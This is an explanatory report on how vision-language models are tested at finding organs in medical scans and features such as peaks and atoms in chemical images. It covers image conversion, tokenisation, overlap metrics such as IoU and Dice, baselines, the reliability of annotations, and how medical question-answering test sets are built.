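# Testing whether vision-language models can find organs in medical scans and patterns in chemical images

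## The images and the models

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Examples include Claude, Gemini, the GPT models, and models with downloadable weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen. People mostly use them on photographs, screenshots and documents. Researchers have built tests of whether these models can also identify organs and lesions in medical scans, and atoms, peaks and textures in chemical images.

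These tests cover recognition, which is identifying what an image or a marked region shows, and localisation, which is giving the position of a named structure as a point, a box or an outline. A model may recognise an abdominal scan and list its organs without being able to locate any of them.

A correct answer to the request "find the left kidney in this CT slice" could be a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around the kidney. If the slice is 512 pixels wide and 512 high, and the kidney spans columns 330 to 405 and rows 270 to 350, those four numbers are the answer. A box that overlaps the true one closely enough usually counts too. The left kidney appears in the right half of the image because radiologists display slices with the patient's left side on the right.

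A chemical counterpart is "find the tallest peak in this diffraction plot". Chemists shine X-rays on a crystalline powder and plot the strength of the scattered beam against its angle. The positions and heights of the peaks identify the crystal. The model has to find the tallest peak and read its angle off the horizontal axis. For silicon, measured with the common copper X-ray source, the right answer is about 28.4 degrees.

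### CT, MRI and X-ray images

In computed tomography (CT), a narrow X-ray beam rotates around the patient and a computer turns the signals into cross-sections, or slices, which it can stack into a three-dimensional image (*Computed Tomography*, 2022, from NIBIB, the US institute for biomedical imaging). The scans used to time the software in *TotalSegmentator* (Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues, 2022) included a small abdominal scan with 280 slices and a head-to-knee scan with 824. Many tests give a VLM a single slice, so if the task is to find the kidney, the person who chose a slice containing it has already done part of the search.

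Each element of the stack, called a voxel, holds a number for how strongly the tissue at that spot weakens X-rays. The numbers are in Hounsfield units (HU), with gas at −1000, water at 0 and metals in the thousands. A scan usually stores 4,096 possible values, while a standard screen shows about 256 greys (Ebert, Franckenberg and colleagues, 2021, *A review of visualization techniques of post-mortem computed tomography data*). Viewing software therefore picks a range of values, called the window, and spreads the greys over it. Values below the window appear black and values above it appear white.

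A window with width W and midpoint L runs from L − W/2 to L + W/2. *Windowing CT*, a page of the online radiology reference Radiopaedia, lists a typical setting for soft tissue in the abdomen with a width of 400 and a midpoint of 50, which covers −150 to 250 HU. Its lung setting covers −1350 to 150 HU.

This choice determines which tissues a viewer can tell apart. Without contrast dye, a liver measures roughly 60 HU and a kidney roughly 30. The two organs are about 19 shades of grey apart in the soft-tissue window and about 5 apart in the lung window. But the soft-tissue window doesn't distinguish lung from the air outside the patient, because both fall below its lower limit. In a teaching example from the University of Vermont's *Windowing*, a large pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) is invisible in the soft-tissue window but easy to see in the lung window.

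Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio pulses instead of X-rays. The magnet lines up protons in the body's water, a radio pulse knocks them out of line, and sensors detect the energy they release as they realign. According to NIBIB's *Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI)*, the timing and amount of energy depend on the tissue, and muscles, ligaments and the brain show up much more clearly than on CT. The same slice can look quite different depending on the MRI settings. According to *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, fat is bright and water dark on a "T1-weighted" image, while water is bright on a "T2-weighted" one.

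MRI has no fixed tissue values like those in CT, where liver is about 60 Hounsfield units. Its voxel values depend on the scanner's settings as well as on the tissue, and they can shift between two scans on the same machine. *Intensity standardization methods in magnetic resonance imaging of head and neck cancer* treats this as a basic problem for any numerical use of the images. A model therefore has to identify organs in MRI by shape, position and relative brightness.

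A plain X-ray is one flat image rather than a stack of slices, so the heart, ribs and spine overlap. Ebert and colleagues note that averaging a CT volume along one direction gives something close to a plain X-ray.

On axial slices (cut across the body) and coronal slices (cut parallel to the chest), the patient's right side is on the left of the image, according to Huang's *Neuroradiology Basics* (2018). It is as if the viewer stood at the patient's feet and looked towards the head. Neurologists often use the opposite arrangement for brain images, according to *Radiological vs neurological conventions*, in the manual for the brain-imaging software library NiBabel. It can therefore be unclear which side is which on an unlabelled brain slice.

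Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, whose header holds the patient's data and the scanning protocol. Claude accepts image formats such as JPEG and PNG and receives none of their metadata, according to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for developers. Someone therefore has to convert the scan first, which permanently fixes the window. The model gets no Hounsfield values or record of orientation unless the prompt supplies them. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) supplied some of this context in *Your other Left!*, a test of relative position on CT slices. Their prompt told the model that the image was an axial slice of an abdominal CT in the soft-tissue window.

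Converting scans to pictures can also leave traces in the images. *Quality-Gated CycleGAN with Frequency-Split Composition* compared exported chest CT pictures with the original scans. Most scans of patients with a clot in the lung had a window width of 400 and had gone through lossy JPEG compression, while the normal scans had wider windows and a lossless format. A model could in principle tell the two groups apart from these differences alone, without using any information about the blood vessels.

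### Chemical images

Chemical images are more varied. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called MaCBench, whose questions give a fair idea of the range.

Structure drawings show a molecule's bonds as lines and mark atoms such as oxygen or nitrogen with letters. Most carbon atoms have no letter and sit at the corners and line ends, so finding a particular carbon atom means finding the right corner or end. Mirror images matter here too, because solid and dashed wedges mark bonds that point towards or away from the viewer, and flipping such a drawing can turn it into a different molecule. Some MaCBench questions ask models to match a hand-drawn molecule to its SMILES string, which represents the structure as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO).

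A reaction scheme places several such drawings around an arrow, with reagents, solvent and temperature in small type above or below it. One example question from MaCBench is "Which solvent was used in the reaction?" To answer, the model must find the right text and identify it as the name of a solvent.

Spectra are plots of peaks. In a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, the position of a peak reflects the chemical surroundings of an atom. One question shows the spectrum of a six-membered ring with two chlorine atoms and asks for the chlorines' relative positions, which a chemist would work out from the number and pattern of the peaks. Mass spectra, whose peaks give the masses of a molecule and its fragments, look similar, as do X-ray diffraction (XRD) patterns. MaCBench's questions about XRD patterns ask for the type of crystal structure as well as the highest peak.

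Of the chemical images, microscope images are the most similar to medical scans. An atomic force microscope moves a very fine tip across a surface and records the height at each point, which software shows as brightness or colour. To find the maximum height of gold islands a few nanometres tall, a model must identify the brightest island and match its colour to the scale, which is usually printed beside the image. CT slices rarely include such a scale.

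### From a picture to an answer

A typical VLM has a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists these parts for one widely used family, and *ResVision* (2026) gives the steps for a newer member, Qwen3.8. The encoder cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Several layers of computation then mix information between patches, so each patch's numbers come to depend on the others. The connecting network merges each two-by-two block of patches into one image token, which represents 32 by 32 pixels. The language model receives these tokens along with the words of the question and produces its answer one piece of text at a time.

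LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, first resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels. InternVL3.5 resizes pictures to 448 by 448 in the setup used in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Claude uses one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels. The calculation for a CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels is as follows.

| Model | Slice after resizing | Image tokens | Width of one token, in pixels of the original slice |
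|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 | 576 | about 21 |
| InternVL3.5 (single view) | 448 × 448 | 256 | 32 |
| Qwen3.8 | 512 × 512 | 256 | 32 |
| Claude | 512 × 512 | 361 | 28 |

The kidney in the opening example is 75 pixels wide, so it spans two to four tokens. In a scan with pixels of about 0.75 millimetres, a nodule 5 millimetres wide spans roughly 7 pixels, or at most a third of a token.

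A model could in principle take the whole abdominal scan in one request. At 361 tokens a slice, its 280 slices come to about 101,000 tokens, and Anthropic allows up to 600 images per request for models with a large enough context window. The 824 slices from head to knee would exceed that limit.

When asked for a location, the model writes the coordinates as text. *An Architecture-Led Hybrid Report on Body Language Detection Project* (2025) contrasts this with a classical object detector, which has a dedicated output stage trained to produce boxes. Writing boxes as text is flexible, because one model can handle any structure a user can name. It is also fragile, because nothing in the mechanism ties the numbers to a region of the image. A model that has learned from text where kidneys usually lie could write a plausible box while barely using the image.

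Claude and Gemini also report coordinates differently. Claude gives pixel positions counted from the top-left corner of the image after any resizing, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. Gemini uses a scale from 0 to 1000 on each axis and puts the vertical coordinate first, as the sample code in Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection* shows. The kidney box above, with its left edge at 330 and its top at 270, would begin "330, 270" in Claude's system and "527, 645" in Gemini's. A tester who mixes up the two systems will mark a good answer wrong. Anthropic adds that Claude's coordinates are approximate and that it did not design Claude to interpret complex scans such as CT or MRI.

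### How small details get lost

The simplest way an image loses detail is by being shrunk before it reaches the encoder. Newer Claude models shrink any image that is more than 2,576 pixels on its long side or needs more than 4,784 tokens. A CT slice is small enough to keep its full size. A chest X-ray of 3000 by 2500 pixels would shrink to about 70 per cent of its width, and to about 40 per cent on the older models, which have a lower limit. Scanned journal pages full of small structure drawings are shrunk too.

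Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured the effect by printing random five-character codes at ten sizes on plain grey backgrounds and recording the letter height at which each of seven models read half the codes correctly. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, that height was 4.2 pixels on an image 1024 pixels wide and 12.0 pixels on one 8000 pixels wide. On real photographs, cutting the image into up to nine tiles and sending them with an overview raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points, so the original files contained much of the detail the models had missed.

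The eye chart also shows that a model can make out details much smaller than a token. A letter 4.2 pixels tall is about a seventh of the height of one of Claude's tokens. But these were black letters on white, which are very common in training data. A faint grey lesion in a grey liver has far less contrast and would probably have to be larger for the model to detect it.

Besides shrinking, *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) identifies two sources of loss that come from the patches. A patch boundary can cut through an important detail, and a large number of uninformative tokens can draw the language model's attention away from the few useful ones. To try to separate the causes, Schild and de Melo added blank white space around 1,000 test images. Space on all sides lowered accuracy by at most 10 per cent, and models that accept images at their original size were barely affected.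 Space in only one direction lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 per cent, although it added fewer tokens. This counts against distraction by extra tokens as the main cause, and Schild and de Melo conclude that long, thin images disrupt the way models encode position. They did not single out scans or spectra, but a spectrum is often a wide, shallow strip, so the finding may well apply to spectra too.

### Specialist segmentation networks

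Software for finding organs in medical scans existed before VLMs. A segmentation network labels every voxel in a scan, for example as "left kidney", "spleen" or "background". These labels form a mask that outlines each structure voxel by voxel. Most of these networks follow a design called U-Net, which compresses the image in stages to identify and locate structures, then expands it back to full size. Direct connections carry fine detail from the compression stages to the expansion stages. nnU-Net is a version that automatically adjusts its settings to suit the data.

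Wasserthal and colleagues trained an nnU-Net on CT scans from the University Hospital Basel to produce TotalSegmentator, which labels 104 structures: 27 organs, 59 bones, 10 muscles and 8 vessels. They kept 65 of their 1,204 scans for testing. On those, the masks had an average Dice score of 0.943, where 1 means perfect overlap with the reference. The typical errors were missing pieces of colon and confusion between neighbouring ribs or vertebrae.

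To save time, the team had earlier versions of the network draw many of the reference masks, then corrected them by hand. This may inflate the scores of networks of the same type. On the 13 structures labeled in both collections, the network scored 0.932 on the Basel scans and 0.849 on the American scans, which came from another hospital. The latter score is still slightly higher than that of a network trained on the American data.

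TotalSegmentator does not take questions or assess whether a kidney looks diseased, and it can find only the structures on its list, which had grown to 117 by the time Wolf and colleagues used it. A VLM can respond to any request put into words, but the coordinates it writes may be wrong. Wolf and colleagues used TotalSegmentator's masks as the answer key for their questions to VLMs, so any rib or vertebra that TotalSegmentator mislabels could become a wrong answer in the key.

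## What it means to locate a structure in an image

A tester can ask about the liver in a CT slice in several ways, and a model may answer one correctly and fail another. In a 512 by 512 pixel slice through the upper abdomen, for example, the liver takes up much of the left half of the image.

The simplest request is to list the organs in the slice. A model that answers "liver, stomach, spleen" may have recognised the liver somewhere in the image. It could also give that list after only identifying the image as an upper abdominal CT, because nearly every slice at that height contains a liver.

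The tester can then draw a red rectangle on the liver and ask what it contains. This question is harder to answer from general knowledge. A model that listed the organs correctly might still call this patch the spleen, which is a similar shade of grey.

If the tester removes the rectangle marking the liver and asks where the liver is, the model has to search the whole slice and give the liver's coordinates. A model that correctly named the organ in the rectangle could still give a box that mostly covers the stomach.

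Outlining the liver means deciding for every pixel whether it belongs to the liver. The liver is roughly wedge-shaped, so even a perfect bounding box includes other tissue, and a model that can write the box may be unable to tell where the liver ends inside it. A liver mask has tens of thousands of pixels, which is a lot to write as text, so researchers usually get an outline by passing the VLM's box or point to a separate segmentation program. The result depends on both the VLM and the program.

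Several tests score naming a structure and locating it separately. *Uni-Med* (2024) uses the same organ boxes for both tasks. The model must produce the box for a given name, and the name for a given box. *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 410 biomedical image datasets, has separate scores for naming the whole image, naming a marked region and finding a named target. Qwen3.8 named the content of 14 per cent of the marked boxes but wrote an acceptable box for only 1.3 per cent of the targets, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored a little under 30 per cent on both.

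The abilities don't strictly build on one another, since a model that knows the usual anatomy could write a fairly good bounding box for the liver without making out the liver in that slice.

### Scoring a point, a box or a mask

The most lenient measure is point accuracy, the share of predicted points that fall inside the true structure. It ignores size, and on a large liver a point can be 80 pixels from the centre and still count as correct. Some tests, such as the one in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025), require the model to write the coordinates of an object's centre, which a person has marked beforehand. Using the centre works badly for curved structures. The colon runs around the edge of the abdomen, so the middle of its bounding box usually lies in the small bowel.

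For boxes and masks, the standard measure is intersection over union (IoU): the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area that they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the regions don't touch. Studies of segmentation more often report the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. That sum counts the shared part twice, so it equals the combined area plus the shared area. Dividing everything by the combined area gives

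Dice = 2J / (1 + J),

where J is the IoU of the same two masks. An IoU of 0.5 is a Dice score of 0.67. The average Dice score of 0.943 for TotalSegmentator corresponds to an IoU of about 0.89, though the conversion is exact only for a single pair of masks and not for averages. Since each number determines the other, reporting both adds nothing, as Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, point out.

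Acc@0.5 turns IoU into a pass mark. It is the share of predicted boxes whose IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

All of these overlap measures depend heavily on the size of the structure. Suppose the true box for a liver is 240 pixels wide and 200 high, and the box for a lesion inside it is 20 by 20. A model predicts both boxes at the right size but 10 pixels too far right and 10 too low. The predicted and true liver boxes share 230 × 190 = 43,700 pixels out of a combined area of 2 × 48,000 − 43,700 = 52,300, or about 84%. The lesion boxes share only 10 × 10 = 100 pixels out of a combined 700, or about 14%.

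| Prediction | Shared area | Combined area | IoU | Dice | Counts at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver box, 10 pixels off both ways | 43,700 | 52,300 | 0.84 | 0.91 | yes |
| Lesion box, 10 pixels off both ways | 100 | 700 | 0.14 | 0.25 | no |
| Whole-liver box, given as the lesion's position | 400 | 48,000 | 0.008 | 0.017 | no |

The liver box can be up to 40 pixels off in both directions and still meet the 0.5 IoU threshold, while the lesion box can be only 3 pixels off. Offsets lower IoU even more in a three-dimensional scan, where a cube 20 voxels wide that is 10 voxels off along each axis has an IoU of 0.07.

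The last row of the table shows a common mistake. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models with requests such as "Locate the liver" and found that they often drew a box around a whole organ when asked for a small lesion. A radiologist might call that answer vague but not wrong, since the lesion is inside the box, yet its IoU is almost as low as that of a box in the wrong lung. For very small targets, *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations on choosing such measures, advises treating the task as detection, where the aim is to find the lesion rather than match its exact extent. A tester could then accept any point within a few millimetres of the lesion.

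Scores also depend on the threshold for counting a box as correct. In *LocAnyMed* (2026), GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 30 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.24 per cent at 0.95. F1 combines the share of predicted boxes that are right with the share of true boxes found. At 0.95, even the liver box above could be off by only 2 pixels in both directions. Some tests also report results at lower thresholds, such as 0.1 and 0.3 in *GroundedSurg* (2026), which covers surgical instruments.

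Average IoU and Acc@0.5 can rank the same models differently. A model with an IoU of 0.45 on every image has an Acc@0.5 of zero. A model that is nearly perfect on half the images and misses the structure completely on the rest has about the same average IoU, but its Acc@0.5 is 50 per cent. The second model is probably more useful if something else can flag its misses.

### What a score has to beat

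How good an IoU of 0.4 is depends on what a program could score without looking at the image. The simplest such program always answers with the same box in the middle. Chen and colleagues ran this centre-box baseline on 418 requests they built from the boxes in SLAKE, a set of radiology images with questions. The baseline scored an average IoU of 0.10 and an Acc@0.5 of 2.6 per cent.

The same trick does far better on other images. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, asked 18 open models to draw a box around the animal in wildlife photographs. Always answering with the average of the true boxes scored an IoU of 0.415, which was higher than the scores of 12 of the 18 models. Photographers tend to center the animal and make it large in the frame, which would explain the difference.

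Rayeed and colleagues adjust for this by reporting a model's gain over the baseline as a fraction of the largest possible gain, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). An IoU of 0.5 then becomes 0.44 on the SLAKE requests and 0.15 on the animal photographs.

The centre box is a weak baseline for organs, though. The request names the organ, so a program without access to the image could return the average box for that organ, and would probably beat the centre box easily. A model that scores somewhat above 0.10 on SLAKE may likewise be relying on anatomy learned from text rather than on the image.

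When the tester offers a list of candidate boxes, the baseline is a random choice, which scores 0.172 in MMBU, roughly what one would expect with six candidates per question. Writing random coordinates would score almost nothing, since a 512 by 512 image has about 17 billion possible boxes. But guessing explains only part of the difference between the two formats. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right box 61 per cent of the time and wrote an acceptable one 24 per cent of the time. Correcting the 61 per cent for guessing with the formula above still leaves about 53 per cent.

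The rest comes from the list itself, which includes a candidate with the right position and size. The model only has to compare a handful of regions, and it can rule some out because they lie on background or are far too large. It doesn't have to find edges to within a few pixels. The list also avoids the problem of coordinate formats, which can affect the score more than anything else. When Rayeed and colleagues read the answers of one model, InternVL3-38B, as pixel positions with a width and height, its IoU was 0.147. When they read the same answers as corner positions on a scale from 0 to 1000, it was 0.829. They tried eight formats for each model before choosing one. D'Cunha and colleagues give their reference boxes in pixels, so some of the near-zero scores for written boxes in MMBU, including that of Qwen3.8, could be partly due to format.

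Testers also have to decide how to score replies that contain no readable box. Counting them as zero gave one model in the animal test an IoU of 0.089, while leaving them out gave 0.170. A readable box can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL on location requests after shuffling the correct boxes among the images. The copy then wrote a well-formed box for all 418 requests, but the average IoU was 0.02.

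### Targets that don't fit a box

So far the target has been a single structure with a clear edge. Many medical targets aren't like that, and for some it's unclear what the right answer would be.

Diffuse disease is the hardest case. In pneumonia, cloudy areas of lung can fade into normal tissue over several centimetres. Chen and colleagues say that masks or points would suit such targets better than the boxes they used, but a mask also needs a definite edge. *Development and evaluation of a 3D annotation software* (2020) compared outlines of COVID-19 lesions in chest CT. The study's radiologists agreed more closely with novices than with another team of radiologists who had outlined the same scans earlier, perhaps partly because the novices used the same software as they did. For diffuse disease, asking a model which lobes are affected probably makes more sense than asking it for a box and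 scoring the edges.

A target with clear edges can still be hard to mark if it is scattered. Cancer that has spread to the spine may appear in five vertebrae, and one box around all five would mostly contain healthy tissue. A mask can leave out the healthy tissue, but it can score well even when it misses lesions. If a liver contains one lesion of 10,000 pixels and two of 100 pixels each, a mask that covers only the large one has a Dice score of 0.99 although it misses two of the three lesions. For this reason, Reinke and colleagues warn against using pixel-level scores when the aim is to find every lesion.

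The alternative is to match predicted boxes with true ones and count the matches. *RadSight* (2026) does this and reports precision (the share of predicted boxes that match a true one) and recall (the share of true boxes that the model found). Its average IoU for images with several boxes includes only the matched pairs. A missed lesion therefore lowers recall but not the average IoU, so the two have to be read together.

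Sometimes the structure isn't in the slice. If the model draws a box anyway, the IoU is 0. If it correctly answers that there is nothing to find, the IoU is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives the example of a healthy patient in a tumour test. Many testers avoid the problem by asking only about structures that are present, as Chen and colleagues did when they generated one request for each annotated object. But then the test doesn't penalize a model that marks a lesion in every healthy liver. It seems better to count correct "not present" answers separately, because a radiologist who asks where the lesion is often doesn't know whether there is one.

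### Who drew the answer key

Every score so far is calculated as if the reference box or mask were correct, which is nearly true for the liver. Five radiologists who worked on *LiMT* (2025), a set of liver scans, reached an average Dice score of 96 per cent with one another on the liver and 88 per cent on its lesions. They all started by correcting the same software-drawn outlines, which may have raised their agreement.

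Other teams found much less agreement on lesions. In *TriALS* (2026), two radiologists who outlined liver lesions had agreement scores of 0.742 on scans with contrast dye and 0.574 on scans without it. These scores reflect disagreement about which lesions were present as well as where their edges lay, because a lesion that only one radiologist marked counted as zero. For cancer in the spine, *Hide-and-Seek Attribution* (2025) reports a Dice score between two radiologists of 0.82 on lesions that make bone denser and 0.49 on lesions that dissolve it. The second radiologist missed a quarter of the dissolving lesions that the first had marked, and added many others.

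*TriALS* treats the agreement between its radiologists as an upper limit for software. This is a sensible rule of thumb but not a strict limit, because a network trained on one radiologist's outlines can learn that person's habits and match their outlines more closely than a colleague would. A model that outlined lesions better than either radiologist would not score higher for it.

Software now drafts many of the masks that mark structures in scans, and its reliability depends on the structure. *LiMT* used a network trained on an older collection of liver scans. The network's masks agreed with the clinicians' at about 90 per cent for the liver but under 10 per cent for tumours, partly because the older collection had marked all tumours as a single type. Without correction, these drafts would have been tolerable for testing models on livers, but test results on tumours would have been meaningless.

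Most teams therefore have people correct the drafts, and some are stricter about test scans than about training scans. *CT-ORG, a new dataset for multiple organ segmentation in computed tomography* uses automatic lung and bone masks for training but hand-corrected ones for testing. A radiologist then reviewed the 21 test scans, and the team refined the masks for 9 of them, mostly in small ways. Correction can also move a mask away from its source. The *VIBESegmentator* team, whose program segments whole-body MRI, closed the gaps between neighbouring structures and notes that this slightly shifted the muscle, fat and bone masks from the originals.

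A small error in a mask can become a large error in a box. *Uni-Med* and other tests compute boxes from masks by taking the outermost pixels on each side. If the software wrongly labels one pixel as lesion 30 columns to the right of the 20-pixel lesion above, the reference box becomes 50 pixels wide. A model that draws the correct box gets an IoU of 0.4 and fails. With the same mistake in the liver mask, a correct liver box would still pass easily.

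Missing labels can also make scores misleading. Many datasets mark only one kind of structure, so an image may contain a second lesion that nobody annotated, and a model that finds it is marked wrong. For *MedSG-Bench*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose image sets with this ambiguity in mind and removed images with unreliable annotations by hand. D'Cunha and colleagues accepted only datasets annotated by people, not by a language model.

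A reference is most trustworthy when several qualified people drew or corrected it, their agreement is on record, and they marked every instance of the target. The effect of errors in the reference depends on the pass mark and the size of the target. An outline that is 5 pixels off hardly affects a liver test with a pass mark of 0.5, but it can decide the result for a small lesion.

### Atoms, bonds and values on an axis

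In a drawing of a molecule, an atom is identified by its connections, for instance "the carbon between the oxygen and the ring". Its pixel position has no chemical meaning, since a chemist can rotate the drawing or stretch a bond and still have the same molecule. A tester can ask the model to point to that carbon and accept any point within a few pixels of the correct corner, which checks whether the model has tied the description to the drawing. Boxes are of little use here. A horizontal bond might be 40 pixels long and 2 pixels thick, and a box that is one pixel too low has an IoU of 0.33. It is better to name the two atoms that the bond joins. Comparing whole molecules needs other measures, which belong with the tests of reading structure drawings.

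In a plot, a feature's position represents a value. Finding the tallest peak in a diffraction pattern and reading its angle off the axis are separate steps, and either can fail without the other. If the axis runs from 10 to 90 degrees over 800 pixels, each pixel covers a tenth of a degree. Germanium has the same type of crystal structure as silicon and a very similar pattern, but its tallest peak is at 27.3 degrees instead of 28.4. On this axis, that is 11 pixels to the left.

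So the tolerance has to be based on the chemistry. Accepting any answer within 20 per cent would allow everything from 22.7 to 34.1 degrees, and a model that confused silicon with germanium would still pass. A limit of 0.2 degrees would be more reasonable for this pair.

Rayeed and colleagues ran a comparable test on photographs of beetles. A red line marked the length or width of the wing cases, a blue line marked a 1-centimetre scale bar, and the model had to give the measurement in centimetres. A baseline that always gave the same length and the same width came within 20 per cent of the truth for 41 per cent of the beetles, and 15 of the 18 models did worse. Some models could still tell long lines from short ones. InternVL3.5-8B ordered the beetles by size fairly well (a correlation of 0.70) but came within 20 per cent for only 26 per cent of them. After the testers removed its consistent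 bias, that figure rose to 51 per cent. Similarly, a model that reads every peak in a diffraction pattern 2 degrees too high would put the peaks in the right order but get every value wrong.

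## How medical question-and-answer test sets are built

Most published scores for VLMs on medical images come from visual question answering (VQA), in which a model receives an image and a written question and replies in text. To build a VQA set, a team must choose images, find out what they show, write questions, settle and check the answers, decide which questions models may train on, and pick a way to score the replies. Teams handle these steps very differently, which is one reason a model can score 80 per cent on one set and 30 per cent on another.

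### Choosing the images

Researchers still use three older sets as standard tests. The oldest is VQA-RAD, which Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) describe in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*. They took its 315 images from MedPix, an open archive of radiology teaching cases, and chose 104 head slices, 107 chest X-rays and 104 abdominal CT slices. They used one image per case so that each shows a different patient. They left out blurred images and any with arrows or circles, which could give away the position of a lesion.

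Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2021) built *SLAKE* from 179 chest X-rays and 463 single CT and MRI slices, taken from three public research collections. Experienced physicians then outlined the organs and diseases in these images, covering 39 organs and 12 diseases in all. VQA-RAD has no such outlines, so it can't be used to test localisation.

The third standard set covers pathology, where hospital images are private and few pathologists have time to annotate them. *PathVQA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses 4,998 images with their captions from two textbooks and an online teaching library. A program extracted pictures and captions from the textbook PDFs and paired them by their order on the page, and the team corrected the mismatches. The images are mixed. According to *Path-RAG* (2024), only 308 of the 849 images behind the open questions in the test part show tissue with the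 standard pink and purple stain.

Later teams wanted far more images, so they turned existing labelled datasets into questions. *OmniMedVQA* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 118,010 images from 73 classification datasets, which label each image with a category such as a diagnosis. The images are of 12 types, from CT to skin photographs, but nearly half come from a single radiology collection, RadImageNet. *GMAI-MMBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses 284 datasets from public sources and hospitals.

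| Set | Questions | Source of the images | How the questions came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 3,515 | teaching cases | clinical trainees wrote them |
| SLAKE | 14,028 | three research collections | doctors picked or edited suggestions |
| PathVQA | 32,799 | textbooks and an online library | a program rearranged captions |
| OmniMedVQA | 127,995 | 73 labelled datasets | templates, reworded by GPT-3.5 |
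| GMAI-MMBench | about 26,000 | 284 labelled datasets | a program combined labels and hints |

### Writing the questions

Lau and colleagues wanted questions that doctors actually ask. They recruited 15 volunteers, mostly medical students who had finished their main hospital rotations, and had each of them write questions about 20 images as if asking a colleague. Each question had to be answerable from the image alone and have only one right answer. Each volunteer then took 20 images from someone else, rephrased that person's questions and also fitted them into fixed templates. Only 1,515 of the resulting 3,515 questions are original, and the rest are 733 rephrasings and 1,267 template versions. About a third of the original questions are about whether something is present, and only 15 involve counting.

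SLAKE's doctors had more help, because the annotation software suggested questions of ten types for each part of the body, such as "What organ system is imaged?", which they could accept, edit or replace. This saves time but makes the questions more uniform. Typical examples in a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, are "Does the picture contain liver?" and "What is the largest organ in the picture?". Some questions require medical knowledge, such as which of the visible organs belong to the digestive system. About half of the 14,028 questions are in English, and the rest are in Chinese.

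For PathVQA, a program parsed each caption and turned its sentences into questions. For example, "The end of the long bone is expanded in the region of epiphysis" became "What is expanded in the region of epiphysis?". The program made questions with the answer "no" by swapping in a random phrase from another caption. The team then proofread all the questions.

A caption often contains information that isn't in the picture, though. One published question, "When are most scars gone?", has the answer "After 1 year of abstinence", which can't be read off an image. Another is "The tumor cells and whose nuclei are fairly uniform, giving a monotonous appearance?". The team seems to have revised many of these questions. Its later paper, *Pathological Visual Question Answering* (2020), has 9 "whose" questions instead of 202 and 51 "when" questions instead of 285, although the total number of questions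 fell by only four.

Hu and colleagues wrote a question template for each dataset and took the answers from the dataset's labels. For a collection of lymphoma images with three possible diagnoses, the question is "What is the specific diagnosis for the cancer cells in this image?" GPT-3.5 then reworded the questions and wrote incorrect answers, so that each question has two to four options.

*Vision Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes how GMAI-MMBench questions combine the type of image, a hint about the clinical task and the level of detail, from the whole image down to a marked region. A program draws the wrong options at random from a pool of labels. An endoscopy example in the GMAI-MMBench team's slides has the options ulcerative colitis, pylorus, esophagitis and polyp. The pylorus is a normal part of the stomach and ulcerative colitis affects the colon, so a model that only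 recognises the organ can probably rule out some options. A doctor writing the question would be more likely to choose diseases that look alike.

Language models can also turn radiology reports into labels. This used to require custom training for each use, but a well-written prompt is now enough, according to *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Flanders, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The same method can produce whole questions, but the model writing them may never see the image. Hu and colleagues point out that GPT-4 wrote the training questions for LLaVA-Med, an early medical VLM, from text alone. A report usually describes an entire scan and often compares it with an earlier one, so a question written from it may be about something that a single slice doesn't show.

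### One mask, three questions

An organ mask can be the basis for several kinds of question. SLAKE stores its organ outlines as a second image, in which each pixel's value stands for an organ. A version on Hugging Face includes a key that translates values such as 70 and 135 into names such as liver and left kidney. Suppose the left kidney has the value 135 and, as in the opening example, lies in columns 330 to 405 and rows 270 to 350 of a 512-by-512-pixel slice.

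To answer the yes/no question "Does the picture contain the left kidney?", a program checks whether the value 135 occurs anywhere in the mask. It does, so the answer is yes. The test set also needs about as many slices without a left kidney, because otherwise a model could score well by always answering yes. Liu and colleagues balanced questions such as "Is this a study of the abdomen?" in this way. However, a missing value reliably means "no" only if the annotators outlined every organ, and many datasets mark only one kind of structure.

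For a multiple-choice question, the program can outline an organ on the slice and ask which organ it is. If the wrong options come from the other labels in the same mask, the choices might be left kidney, spleen, pancreas and stomach, and the model has to tell neighbouring organs apart. If they come from all the labels in the dataset, the choices might be left kidney, brain, heart and bladder, and the model could answer correctly just by recognising that the scan shows the upper abdomen.

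For a box question, the program converts the mask to a box, so the answer to "Locate the left kidney" is 330, 270, 405, 350. Some sets give the width and height instead of the second corner, so the answer becomes 330, 270, 75, 80. A random guess is right half the time on the yes/no question and a quarter of the time on the multiple-choice question, but it almost never produces an acceptable box.

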